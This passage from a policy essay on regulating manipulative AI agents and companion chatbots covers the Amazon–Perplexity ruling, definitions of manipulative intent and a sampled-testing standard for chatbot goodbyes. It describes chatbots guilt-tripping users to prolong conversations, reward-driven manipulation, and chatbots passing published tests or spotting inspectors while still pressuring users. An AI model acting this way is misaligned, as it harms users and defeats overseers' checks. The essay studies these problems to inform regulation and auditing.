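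The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the court's conclusion that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law.

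WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to AI agents. According to William Fry's commentary, the European proposal also treats an agent following a consumer's instructions as acting for that consumer.

The decision concerned only a temporary order and two laws against unauthorised access. It did not establish a general right to send an agent or require Amazon to make its shop work for agents. An agent whose own servers connected directly to Amazon might get a different result. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*.

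Much of the dispute is about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Amazon has accused Perplexity of disguising its assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, as Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports. A shop has good reasons to want to know when software is placing orders, such as investigating fraud or working out why so many customers are returning the same product. But a shop that can recognise agents can also block them, charge their users more or show the agents misleading pages that no person sees.

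A standard could require agents to identify themselves and shops to treat them the same as other customers. Shops could use the identification for security, but not to offer worse prices or make it harder to back out. Inspectors could check this by making the same purchase with an ordinary browser and with an identified agent. If agents had to identify themselves without this protection, shops could exploit them much more easily. Shops would probably object that they should be free to decide whom they serve and how, and judging by Amazon's lawsuit, some would fight hard for that.

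*Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* describes Busch's more ambitious proposal that the law require standard interfaces through which software can buy, cancel and withdraw from contracts, with a built-in way to signal consent. An agent could then send a cancellation request directly instead of having to find the right button. This would remove many opportunities for obstruction, though a shop could still respond slowly or send inaccurate information about its products.

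### When confirmation becomes a habit

Much of Article 26 relies on people paying attention when an agent asks for approval. But an agent that asks about every box of washing powder could teach them to approve purchases as automatically as they accept cookies. The provider would then have a record of informed consent to purchases that nobody had really considered. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, makes this criticism more broadly, arguing that the Act still leaves too much of the work to users.

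The experiment with Operator offers only limited reassurance. People almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm it, such as when placing an order. But the sessions lasted about an hour and participants knew that researchers were watching, so people may be much less careful at home, after many such requests.

One reply is that the middle setting lets people save their attention for purchases that matter. If an agent makes 40 purchases a month and only three cost more than €100, a €100 limit cuts confirmations from 40 to three. This works less well if the provider earns a commission on most purchases, because the conflict rule would then require confirmation for most of the other 37. The extra interruptions might lead some users to switch to an agent without commissions, but others would learn to approve everything.

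A confirmation can be useful even if people barely read it. Someone who asked for one vacuum cleaner will probably notice a total for two. Confirmations are much worse at revealing that a better product exists or that a commission influenced the choice. For those problems, limiting what the agent may do is safer than asking the user to approve it. For instance, a law could forbid agents from letting commissions affect their rankings.

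The AI Watchdog results suggest that a longer or more demanding confirmation is not necessarily better. A provider could put the price, the seller and any commission on one short screen, ask the user to confirm several small purchases together, and reserve separate alerts for anything unusual.

Regulators could test whether confirmations still work by recruiting regular users of an agent and, with their agreement, having it occasionally propose something plainly wrong, such as shoes in the wrong size or a product that costs twice the agreed limit. The share of these mistakes that users catch would show whether they are still checking. If they catch nine in ten during the first week and three in ten after two months, confirming has largely become a habit, even if the screen looks clear to an inspector.

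## Do intent-based definitions do better?

A companion chatbot can beg its user to stay and still comply with any limit on the number of steps, and a company can break such a limit by building a confusing form by mistake. Counting steps doesn't show what the company was trying to do, which many people would want to know first. An intent test is based on that aim, but it has to specify what a manipulator must intend and, for a chatbot, whose intention counts.

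### What a manipulator is trying to do

The philosopher Robert Noggle set out a well-known account of manipulation in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that beliefs, desires and emotions can meet or fall short of an ideal. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and a person's attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short in one of these ways. For example, a company manipulates its users if it sets out to make them feel guilty about going to bed, because going to bed wrongs nobody and guilt therefore does not suit the situation.

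The word "trying" makes this an intent test. Suppose two shop assistants each tell a customer that burglaries in the area have doubled. One made the figure up to sell an alarm, and the other misread a newspaper. Both customers end up with the same false belief and buy the same alarm, so nobody could tell the assistants apart from a transcript or the sales figures. Noggle's account distinguishes them by what each was trying to do, and it also covers a lie that the customer doesn't believe.

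Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether the belief or emotion is faulty. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standards, while other philosophers prefer an objective standard. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, discusses an example of Anne Barnhill's in which this matters. A father, Mike, thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice, and he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Mike sincerely believes she ought to feel guilty, so by his standards her guilt is not faulty, yet Barnhill and Klenk both treat this as manipulation.

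A company that sincerely thought lonely people were better off talking to its chatbot could use the same defence. An objective standard would rule it out, but then somebody would have to judge how much guilt is appropriate, and knowing the company's intentions wouldn't help.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that online manipulation is wrong because it is hidden. Their article *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites journalists' findings that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A teenager who sees such an advertisement cannot see why it appeared at that moment, and it is hard to resist an influence without knowing about it.

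Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to this hidden-influence account, but Klenk's deeper objection is that it counts an influence as manipulation only if the influence stays hidden. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, then on this account the salesman has not manipulated anyone, so the verdict on his conduct depends on how alert the buyer was. Klenk argues that this wrongly looks for manipulation in the target instead of the manipulator, and that it would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining companies. A regulator would also have to find out what each user had noticed. Counting attempts at hidden influence as manipulation would avoid the problem, but Klenk points out that Susser and coauthors reject this option.

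### When indifference is enough

Klenk's own account requires much less of a manipulator. Someone manipulates another person if they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by some method, and do not care whether the method shows the other person any reasons for it. The manipulator need not want to mislead or harm anyone, or to hide what they are doing.

One of his examples is the meditation app Headspace, which sends its users reminders called "Mindful Moments". On his definition, whether the designers are manipulating users depends on why they chose these reminders. They are if they would have sent the reminders even without giving users any reason to be mindful, because reminders increase use of the app, but not if they chose them to help people see why meditating is worthwhile.

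Other philosophers have also relaxed the intent requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this.

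Such accounts fit the way companies often build products. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts and keeps whatever increases use. If the algorithm keeps a message that makes users feel guilty, nobody chose the message for that reason, so it would not count as manipulation under a strict intent test. On Klenk's account, the company is manipulating people if it wanted the extra use and did not care how the message produced it.

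The drawback is that this definition is very broad. Klenk accepts that it covers many sales, since sellers rarely aim to show buyers their reasons, and much of what parents do with small children. His position is consistent because he does not regard manipulation as wrong by definition. But a law that banned everything he calls manipulation would ban advertising jingles, so a law based on his definition would need a further condition, such as harm or the user's clear refusal.

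Klenk also suspected that machines could hardly avoid manipulating people, because most machines could not understand causes, let alone reasons. That argument is much weaker now that chatbots can explain at length why someone should go to bed. A harder question under his definition is whether a chatbot chooses a message because it reveals a reason or because it gets results.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

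*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates four properties that a definition of manipulation might include. A companion chatbot trained to prolong conversations illustrates all four.

A system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it increases the system's reward during training. If pleas keep users talking, this chatbot has an incentive to plead. The incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because the chatbot may never discover the tactic during training. A chatbot can also plead without any incentive, by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it was trained on.

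A system has *intent* if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. Carroll and colleagues use intent to separate systematic patterns from accidents, and stress that they are not making a claim about machine minds. Suppose a system trying random actions during training happens on one that is covert, harmful and well rewarded. A definition without an intent requirement would count this single accident as manipulation. But they also note, as a reason against including intent, that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it or how much of it should count.

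*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but does not agree is being coerced. Janice's case fits none of these categories well. She knew what her father was doing and did not welcome it, but "coerced" seems too strong because she could still have taken the trip.

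*Harm* depends on values. Software that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, so comparing people before and after they use a system is a poor test of harm. The alternative is to estimate how they would have changed without the system, but somebody has to decide what "without the system" means, which is the same problem as choosing a neutral cookie banner.

### The developer, the company and the model

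Suppose a company builds a companion app on another developer's general language model, instructs the model to keep users engaged, and trains it further to prolong conversations. The chatbot starts to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye, although nobody at either company wrote or requested such messages. This is plausible, since the chatbot in the Google DeepMind experiments used some manipulative tactics without being told to.

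*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the designers, the product or service, and the user as places to look for an intention. It also suggests relying on foreseeable effects, as negligence law does with harm.

The developer's intent is the least promising candidate. The developer may have wanted a model that could write convincing fiction, which requires some knowledge of guilt trips. Its intent would matter much more if it had trained the model to be clingy or marketed it for that purpose.

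The company behind the app is the natural one to hold responsible, because it chose the reward, earns the money and can read the conversations. But it was aiming for longer conversations, and in the first week it may not have known how the chatbot was achieving them. That excuse is much weaker once the company has read the transcripts and left the chatbot unchanged. California's privacy regulation treats businesses similarly when they learn what a design does and keep it.

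Users' intentions can matter too. Someone who asks for a jealous character in a story has less reason to complain when the character sulks, but has not asked to be kept up at night.

The model produces the pleas, and evidence of what it is pursuing could help explain why they keep appearing. But it cannot pay a fine or redesign itself. Carroll and colleagues rightly insist that attributing intent to a system does not excuse its designers. If it did, a company could blame the model for behaviour that the company's own training rewarded.

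### A formal definition of intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome as intended if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to produce the outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

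Ward and colleagues then refine this in two ways. First, they let several outcomes count together, because people often act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice, for example, gives to charity to help others, impress her friends and pay less tax, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Second, outcomes count together only if no smaller set of them would be enough. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice receives but which played no part in her decision.

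The definition also covers only circumstances in which the action makes a difference. For example, a spy might send signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this, even though the spy wanted it to happen.

For software, Ward and colleagues compare the system's actual policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative policy. Leaving out some notation, the central condition is:

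*E*(reward under the actual policy) ≤ *E*(reward under the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed)

Here *E* is the average the system expects. The guaranteed outcome is whatever the actual policy would have produced, and the guarantee must cover as few outcomes and circumstances as possible. If the condition holds, producing that outcome was the reason to prefer the actual policy.

### A model rewarded for long conversations

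Suppose a companion chatbot earns a reward of 1 if the user is still talking ten minutes after saying goodbye, and 0 otherwise. Of every ten users, one would stay whatever the chatbot wrote, three would stay only if it pleaded, and six would leave regardless.

| Users | Chatbot pleads | Chatbot says goodnight | Chatbot says goodnight, and the three are guaranteed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
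| 3 in 10 | Stay | Leave | Stay |
| 6 in 10 | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Average reward | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Pleading earns the chatbot more than saying goodnight, but that advantage would disappear if the three persuadable users were certain to stay. If the chatbot pleaded because of the reward, it intended to keep those three, but it did not intentionally keep the user who would have stayed anyway.

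The definition also counts the means to an outcome as intended. If the three users stay because they feel guilty, guaranteeing their guilt would keep them just as well, so the chatbot intended the guilt too. If they stay out of curiosity and happen to feel guilty, the guilt is a side effect. Their lost sleep is a side effect in both cases, even if it is predictable.

A law against intending to harm users would not cover this chatbot, because harming them does not increase its reward. Connecticut's wording, which covers manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction" with minors, fits it much better.

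However, an intention to keep people talking is not enough to make a chatbot manipulative. A chatbot that kept the same three users talking by telling them something useful would have the same intention. Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender that can maximise viewing either by matching people's tastes or by showing them addictive content. By their definition, the recommender intends to maximise viewing in both cases, so a regulator would still have to judge whether the means are acceptable.

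Applying the definition to a real chatbot is harder, because nobody can directly read a language model's expected rewards. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test. An observer changes the situation so that the outcome is already guaranteed, then checks whether the system behaves differently. They tried this on GPT-4, a long-outdated OpenAI model. When they instructed it to make a user say "banana", it dropped hints until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

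An inspector could test the companion chatbot by writing, "Goodnight, though I'll stay and chat for another half hour." If its pleas to stay stopped, that would suggest it had been trying to keep the user. But a chatbot that only imitated ordinary conversation would stop too, because it makes no sense to beg someone not to leave once they have said they are staying. The test could therefore indicate an intention where there was none.

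Ward and colleagues ran into a related difficulty. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. More plausibly, naming the explosive made the model recognise the danger or give it more weight.

The test can also miss a chatbot that pleads out of habit. Ward and colleagues discuss software trained to collect a coin at the far end of each level in a video game. When researchers put the coin right in front of the software, it still ran to the end of the level. By the behavioural test, it had not intended to get the coin, although its training had rewarded it for doing so. A chatbot rewarded for long conversations might learn to plead at every goodbye, whether or not the plea makes any difference. By the same test, it would not intend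 to prolong the conversation, even though its users would receive the same messages and the company would gain the same extra minutes.

Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches their definition of intent for a system that makes the best possible choice after every change and departs from its default only when it strictly gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 fit this description closely enough for the test to be informative, but acknowledge that it is unclear how well language models fit it. For now, the test is better suited to research than to proving a violation in court.

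### Purpose and effect in the law

The EU's AI Act appears to require intent in one phrase and drop it in another. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

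One way to reconcile the two phrases is to require a deliberate technique but not a deliberate result. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) connect "purposefully" with intent, and use intent to separate deliberate from incidental manipulation. On that reading, an authority would first have to find a person's or system's purpose behind the technique, and could then rely on the technique's effect.

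The February 2025 version of the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* requires less, since nobody has to intend harm. It counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", for example because their training data contained many manipulative techniques. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues for this possibility. It adds that the objective of distorting behaviour may be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own, and that the effect of distorting behaviour is enough if none of them had that objective.

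"Merely incidental" manipulation is exempt, but only if the provider has taken appropriate measures against reasonably likely significant harm. This condition shifts attention from the provider's intent to its care. How often the behaviour occurs would be sensible evidence of whether it is incidental. If a chatbot pleads with users to stay at one goodbye in 500, that may be an accident, but 200 in 500 is a pattern.

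The guidelines give the example of a wellbeing chatbot that is meant to encourage healthy habits but exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably have expected serious injuries and did not take suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend the harm. According to the Commission, the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it does not depend on the hidden-influence account.

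The harm requirement limits the ban far more than the word "purposefully" does. A plea that delays someone's bedtime by a minute would not meet it, but a companion app that made people emotionally dependent and contributed to suicidal behaviour could. The Commission recognises that psychological harm may build up over time. It also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

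The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The court could still decide that "purposefully" requires more than the Commission thinks.

The Digital Services Act is simpler because either purpose or effect is enough, as *DSA Recital 67*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, confirms. An authority can use emails that reveal the purpose or user data that shows the effect. The AI Act requires significant harm, but neither the Digital Services Act nor California's privacy regulation, which puts effect first, does.

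Financial law shows that legislators can choose whether to require intent for similar conduct. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in Britain.

### Four cases

Suppose an interface standard requires symmetry of choice, measured by the number of steps each option takes. The following cases differ in whether a person intended to manipulate anyone and whether the interface meets the standard.

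| | Interface standard met | Interface standard broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent present** | A company tells its chatbot to make departing users feel guilty, but closing the app takes one tap | A company builds a six-screen cancellation process to wear customers down |
| **Intent absent** | A chatbot has learned to plead with departing users, though nobody at the company planned it | A small shop installs a ready-made cookie banner without noticing that refusing takes an extra click |

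Both tests catch the six-screen cancellation process, but counting screens is much faster than resolving a dispute over what the company intended, which can take years.

Of the tests compared here, only the intent test covers the company that ordered the guilt trips. A rule about wording, like Oregon's on messages to minors, could also cover it, but only if the drafters had anticipated the tactic. An intent test would still apply if the company switched from guilt to promises of a secret.

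Only the design test counts the shop's banner as manipulative. It does so rightly, because the banner pushes visitors towards accepting whether or not the shopkeeper noticed. But the same test could wrongly count a clinic's identity check as manipulative, even though the check protects patients' records. The intent test would avoid that mistake, but it would also miss the shop's banner.

Neither test covers the chatbot that learned to plead, unless the law also counts the model's own intent. This gap is most worrying for conversational AI, because models write the messages and companies may train them without choosing any particular tactic. An effect test would cover the chatbot if its pleas kept people talking against their wishes. Klenk's account would also cover it if the company wanted longer conversations and did not care how the chatbot achieved them.

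An intent test can also be too broad. A tutoring chatbot that encourages a pupil to finish the last exercise would fail a test based only on whether a system aimed to prolong a conversation. If only the company's plans mattered, a cancellation process that customers find easy could fail because of a manager's incriminating memo.

### The best replies

Supporters of design tests object that nobody can directly observe a company's intentions, let alone a model's. Supporters of intent-based definitions can answer that courts routinely infer intent from conduct. If a company compares ten farewell messages, finds that the cruellest one keeps the most users, and sends it to everybody, a court could probably infer its purpose without a memo. Where internal documents exist, they can be strong evidence, as they were against Amazon's executives.

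Intent also matters for fairness. Calling a company manipulative is a serious accusation, and a company that made an honest mistake has reason to resent it. Counting steps cannot distinguish that company from one that designed the same screen to trap people.

Supporters of design tests can accept this and still reject intent as a condition for enforcement. A customer who cannot find the cancel button keeps paying, whether the company hid it or forgot it. A company can check a design against a published standard before releasing it, but it may not know how a court will later interpret its motives. Exceptions for identity checks, and a chance to correct minor violations, would deal with many of the cases where a design wrongly fails a simple count.

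A strict intent test also discourages companies from studying why their customers struggle, because doing so creates evidence against them. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar worry raised by the legal scholar Lauren Willis. Most American law on deceptive trade practices does not require intent, but courts still treat intent as key evidence, and there is little precedent for finding it in an algorithm.

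That seems a decisive reason not to require proof of intent for every violation, especially violations by AI systems, but it isn't a reason to ignore intent when setting penalties. The shop should have to fix its banner, while the company that planned six screens to exhaust its customers should pay a large fine.

Carelessness is a better standard than intent for messages that nobody planned. An authority could ask whether the company tested how its chatbot responds to goodbyes, what it found and what it changed. These questions are about conduct and records, and a company that never ran the tests could not use ignorance as a defence.

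## What would a testable standard for conversations look like, and how could it be evaded?

Whether a company tested its chatbot matters little until someone decides what counts as passing. The American laws on companion chatbots require "reasonable measures" but do not specify how many failures are acceptable. The standard below illustrates how a legislator could fill that gap; it is not an existing proposal.

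### An illustrative standard

| Clause | What a tester measures | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Release.** The chatbot's first reply to a clear goodbye accepts it and adds no reason to stay. | The share of goodbyes that take more than one turn | Anyone with an account |
| **No repeated appeal.** Once a user has refused a request, the chatbot does not press it again. | The share of refusals that another appeal follows | Anyone with an account and a script in which the user refuses |
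| **Equal effort.** Declining an offer takes no more messages, questions or time than accepting it. | The difference between two conversations that match up to the offer | Anyone with two accounts |
| **Paid recommendations.** The chatbot discloses any payment in the same message as the recommendation. | The share of paid recommendations that carry a disclosure | An authority or auditor who can see the company's contracts |

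The release clause is stricter than ordinary manners, since even a single "Leaving already?" would violate it. But testers don't have to decide which questions are merely friendly. The clause needs an exception for warnings the user would regret missing, such as one about an unsaved document.

The ban on repeated appeals matters most when the user hasn't clearly said goodbye. If a user hints that it is getting late, the chatbot may ask them to stay, but it may not ask again once they say no. The same rule would apply to an offer of a paid upgrade or a request for a photo.

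The proposed Digital Fairness Act contains similar ideas. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, its blacklist of ten deceptive designs includes repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision and making refusal deliberately complicated. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". An authority could therefore object to pressure on someone who kept chatting but bought nothing, if it could show that the blacklist or the general ban covers a chatbot's messages.

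Suppose a companion app subject to the equal-effort clause offers a more realistic voice for €8 a month. A user who types "yes" goes straight to the payment page. A user who types "no" is asked what is holding them back, then offered a cheaper plan, and has to refuse each time. Accepting takes one message and declining takes three, so the app fails. Like California's symmetry rule, the clause only forbids making it harder to decline than to accept, so the app could still ask for confirmation before it charges anyone. Ignoring the offer would have to count as declining it.

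The clause on paid recommendations borrows from the European proposal's conflict-of-interest rule for agents. Legal 500 reports that the rule's recitals mention sponsored suggestions. Of the four clauses, this clause is the only one that an outsider cannot test from the conversation alone.

### Why chatbots need sampling

A cancellation page usually stays the same from one hour to the next, so an inspector can record it once. A chatbot's wording is normally partly random, so the same goodbye can get a kind reply on one attempt and a plea to stay on the next. If a chatbot pleads at one goodbye in ten, a single trial will miss this 90% of the time, ten trials 35% of the time, and thirty trials about 4% of the time.

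Suppose an authority tests the release clause with 300 goodbyes and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is 4.9% at a failure rate of 1%, and smaller at higher rates. The authority can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. On a service that receives a million goodbyes a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures daily.

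Five failures in 300 trials give an observed rate of 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for the true rate of about 0.7% to 3.8%. This result would not settle whether the company had broken a legal limit of 1%. Twenty-five failures in 1,500 trials would give the same observed rate but an interval of about 1.1% to 2.4%, entirely above the limit. The extra 1,200 trials would cost little because software can conduct the conversations.

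A limit of zero failures works badly, though it looks simpler. A chatbot that fails at one goodbye in a thousand would fail a test requiring 300 clean trials about 26% of the time. Chance can also help a company that tests itself. If its chatbot's true failure rate is 1%, a set of 300 trials has only a 5% chance of being clean, but if the company repeats the test 20 times, the chance of at least one clean set is about 63%. A standard should fix the number of trials in advance and require companies to report every set they run.

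Grading adds its own errors. If an AI grader wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies, a chatbot that never fails will still be marked as failing on about six replies in 300. People should check every reply the grader flags and a sample of those it passes.

### Three hundred trials of what?

These figures assume that each trial is an independent draw from the conversations the authority cares about. Repeating one script 300 times does not meet that assumption. Suppose a chatbot lets cheerful users leave but always pleads with anyone who has mentioned a recent breakup to stay, and 5% of users have mentioned one. If the authority ran a script in which a cheerful user says goodnight, all 300 trials would be clean. It would report a failure rate below 1% when the real rate was 5%.

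Survey statisticians use a formula for a milder version of this problem. If a tester runs *n* trials in total, with *m* trials per scenario, they give about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent trials. The value *r* measures how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different scenarios) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that *r* is 0.5, that the tester picked the scenarios at random from real use, and that none of the 300 trials failed.

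| Scenarios | Repetitions of each | Worth about this many independent trials | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 60 | 5 | 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 30 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 300 | 2 | 78% |

The value of *r* is a guess, and the formula is rough when there are only a few scenarios. But the advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A tester who can run 300 conversations should write as many different scenarios as possible and run each once or twice.

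Long histories are similarly hard to test. In the farewell audit of six companion apps, the goodbye came after four replies from the chatbot, and ImpactBench's conversations had at most six turns. A companion app may store and draw on months of nightly conversations with a user, and tests from a new account can't show how it treats that person. Testers could keep accounts going for weeks, but each would take far more work than a short conversation. If they found no failures in 30 such accounts, they could conclude only that the failure rate for long-standing users was below about 10%.

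### Who would write and run the tests

This arithmetic doesn't help if the company being tested picks easy scenarios. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, argues for outside audits. Belli argues that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI models, rely mainly on self-assessment, in which a company chooses the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes a result that no one else has to confirm.

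Belli's preferred model is EU food law. The law defines "safe", businesses keep documented procedures, and national authorities take samples. Voluntary access for researchers is a poor substitute because a company can withdraw it. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising, and in 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data for academics.

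Other proposals would make companies prove that their designs are fair. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a checklist published in March 2026 by BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, would require businesses to prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. It also asks for fairness by design and by default. In a policy brief for the DSA Observatory, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) likewise want traders to explain suspicious practices and disclose the relevant evidence. EDRi (2026) would also hold suppliers of cookie-banner software accountable for manipulative templates. A similar rule for chatbots could cover a developer that sells ready-made companion characters to other companies.

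DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission that a blanket duty of fairness by design would create vague standards, and that reversing the burden of proof would encourage "defensive over-compliance". The complaint is reasonable against a general duty but much weaker against a rule that states a limit and a number of trials. A law could also use a consumer group's test only to trigger a closer check. If the group found five failures in 300 trials, for example, the company would have to hand over results from a larger sample, and the authority would base its decision on those.

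Freshfields has the opposite worry, that bans on specific features date quickly and that prescriptive design rules hold back experimentation. The illustrative clauses avoid some of this because they limit what happens to the user and leave the company free to choose how its chatbot achieves it. CERRE suggests accompanying design requirements with guidance and examples of best practice, which would let an authority update the scenarios without reopening the law. (CERRE discloses that Apple, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok were among the members that supported its project.)

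Formal technical standards have not gone this far. IEEE, an engineering association that writes such standards, published one in 2024 on systems that emulate empathy. It covers ethical design practice but sets no maximum failure rate for how systems respond when a user says goodbye.

### How websites adapted

Some companies changed the features that regulators measured. A few months after France fined it over its cookie banners, Google added a "Reject all" button in Europe, which made refusing cookies easier. While the FTC was investigating Amazon, the company removed only one click from the process of cancelling Prime on a computer.

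Equal buttons do not guarantee an equal choice, however, because counting steps doesn't show whether refusing costs money. Some European news sites now offer one button that accepts tracking and another that leads to a paid subscription. Meta introduced a similar choice on Facebook and Instagram in 2023, and the European Commission fined it €200 million in 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

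Some businesses responded to California's opt-out signals with new pop-ups, and most of the German news sites in the newspaper study lacked a compliant cancellation button. These cases show several ways of responding to a rule, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common evasion is.

Repeated choices can also wear people out, even if each one is fair. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that companies turned cookie consent into an "obstacle course" and then used people's frustration as an argument against privacy law. This is an advocate's interpretation, not a measurement. Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens in the European Parliament, expects this to work like cookie banners, with people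 having to accept or refuse features each time they open a service (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Gesetz zur digitalen Fairness*). The Commission had considered having the features off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models, according to Domínguez de Olazábal.

This is a reason to require chatbots to accept a user's goodbye by default. Otherwise, a companion chatbot could technically offer a choice by opening every conversation with "Would you like me to accept your goodbyes tonight?"

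### Passing the test and keeping the pressure

A company could train its chatbot on the goodbyes in a published test. The chatbot would then accept "I think I'll log off now" every time but still plead with someone who writes "ok bed, my eyes are closing". Training on a narrow set of examples can easily produce this even if nobody intends it. Testers can check for it by keeping half the scripts secret. If a chatbot fails 0.3% of the published goodbyes and 6% of the secret ones, it has learned the published examples without learning the general rule. A company that wanted to cheat could also identify inspectors by their new accounts, much as some websites already block traffic from government addresses.

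Pressure is harder to catch when it comes earlier in the conversation. At half past ten, before the user has mentioned sleep, a chatbot might write, "Promise you won't leave me alone tonight." When the user says goodbye an hour later, the chatbot lets them go at once and passes the release clause, though the promise may already have kept them up. Testers could also count appeals in the ten messages before a goodbye, an approach similar to EDRi's proposal to count "cumulative or cross-step friction". But a wider window will include more ordinary affection, and graders will disagree more often.

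Albert, Sax and Helberger think this kind of problem is built into rules about individual decisions. In their view, services that profit from attention wear people down and shape their habits over time, so the law should ban designs that structurally subject users to the provider's interests. Such a ban would cover the early promise, but it would be much harder to test than a rule about the reply to a goodbye.

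A chatbot could also personalise its pleas, for example by pleading only with the loneliest 3% of users. Inspectors using newly opened accounts would almost certainly miss this, however many accounts they used. A random sample of 300 real users would have only about a one in 9,000 chance of including none of that 3%.

Article 29 of the European proposal is aimed at evasion. Sibony and colleagues summarise it as a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's chapter on digital fairness. In cross-border cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

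Article 29 would fit a chatbot that behaves well only when it recognises an inspector, but it fits the early promise less well. If the rule covers only what happens after a goodbye, pressure an hour earlier does not obviously undermine compliance, and an authority would do better to rely on the general ban on manipulative interfaces. Article 29 also protects only the duties in its own chapter, so the four illustrative clauses would first have to be added there, perhaps through the Commission's power to add designs to the blacklist. An authority would still have to discover the evasion, usually by comparing test conversations with real ones.

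### Reading real conversations

Only the user and the company can normally see a conversation with a chatbot. Belli notes that outside auditors may therefore have to ask users to donate theirs, which is slow and difficult. Donors are also unlikely to be typical. Users who are ashamed of how much they depend on a companion chatbot may be the least likely to share their transcripts, even though their goodbyes may most need checking.

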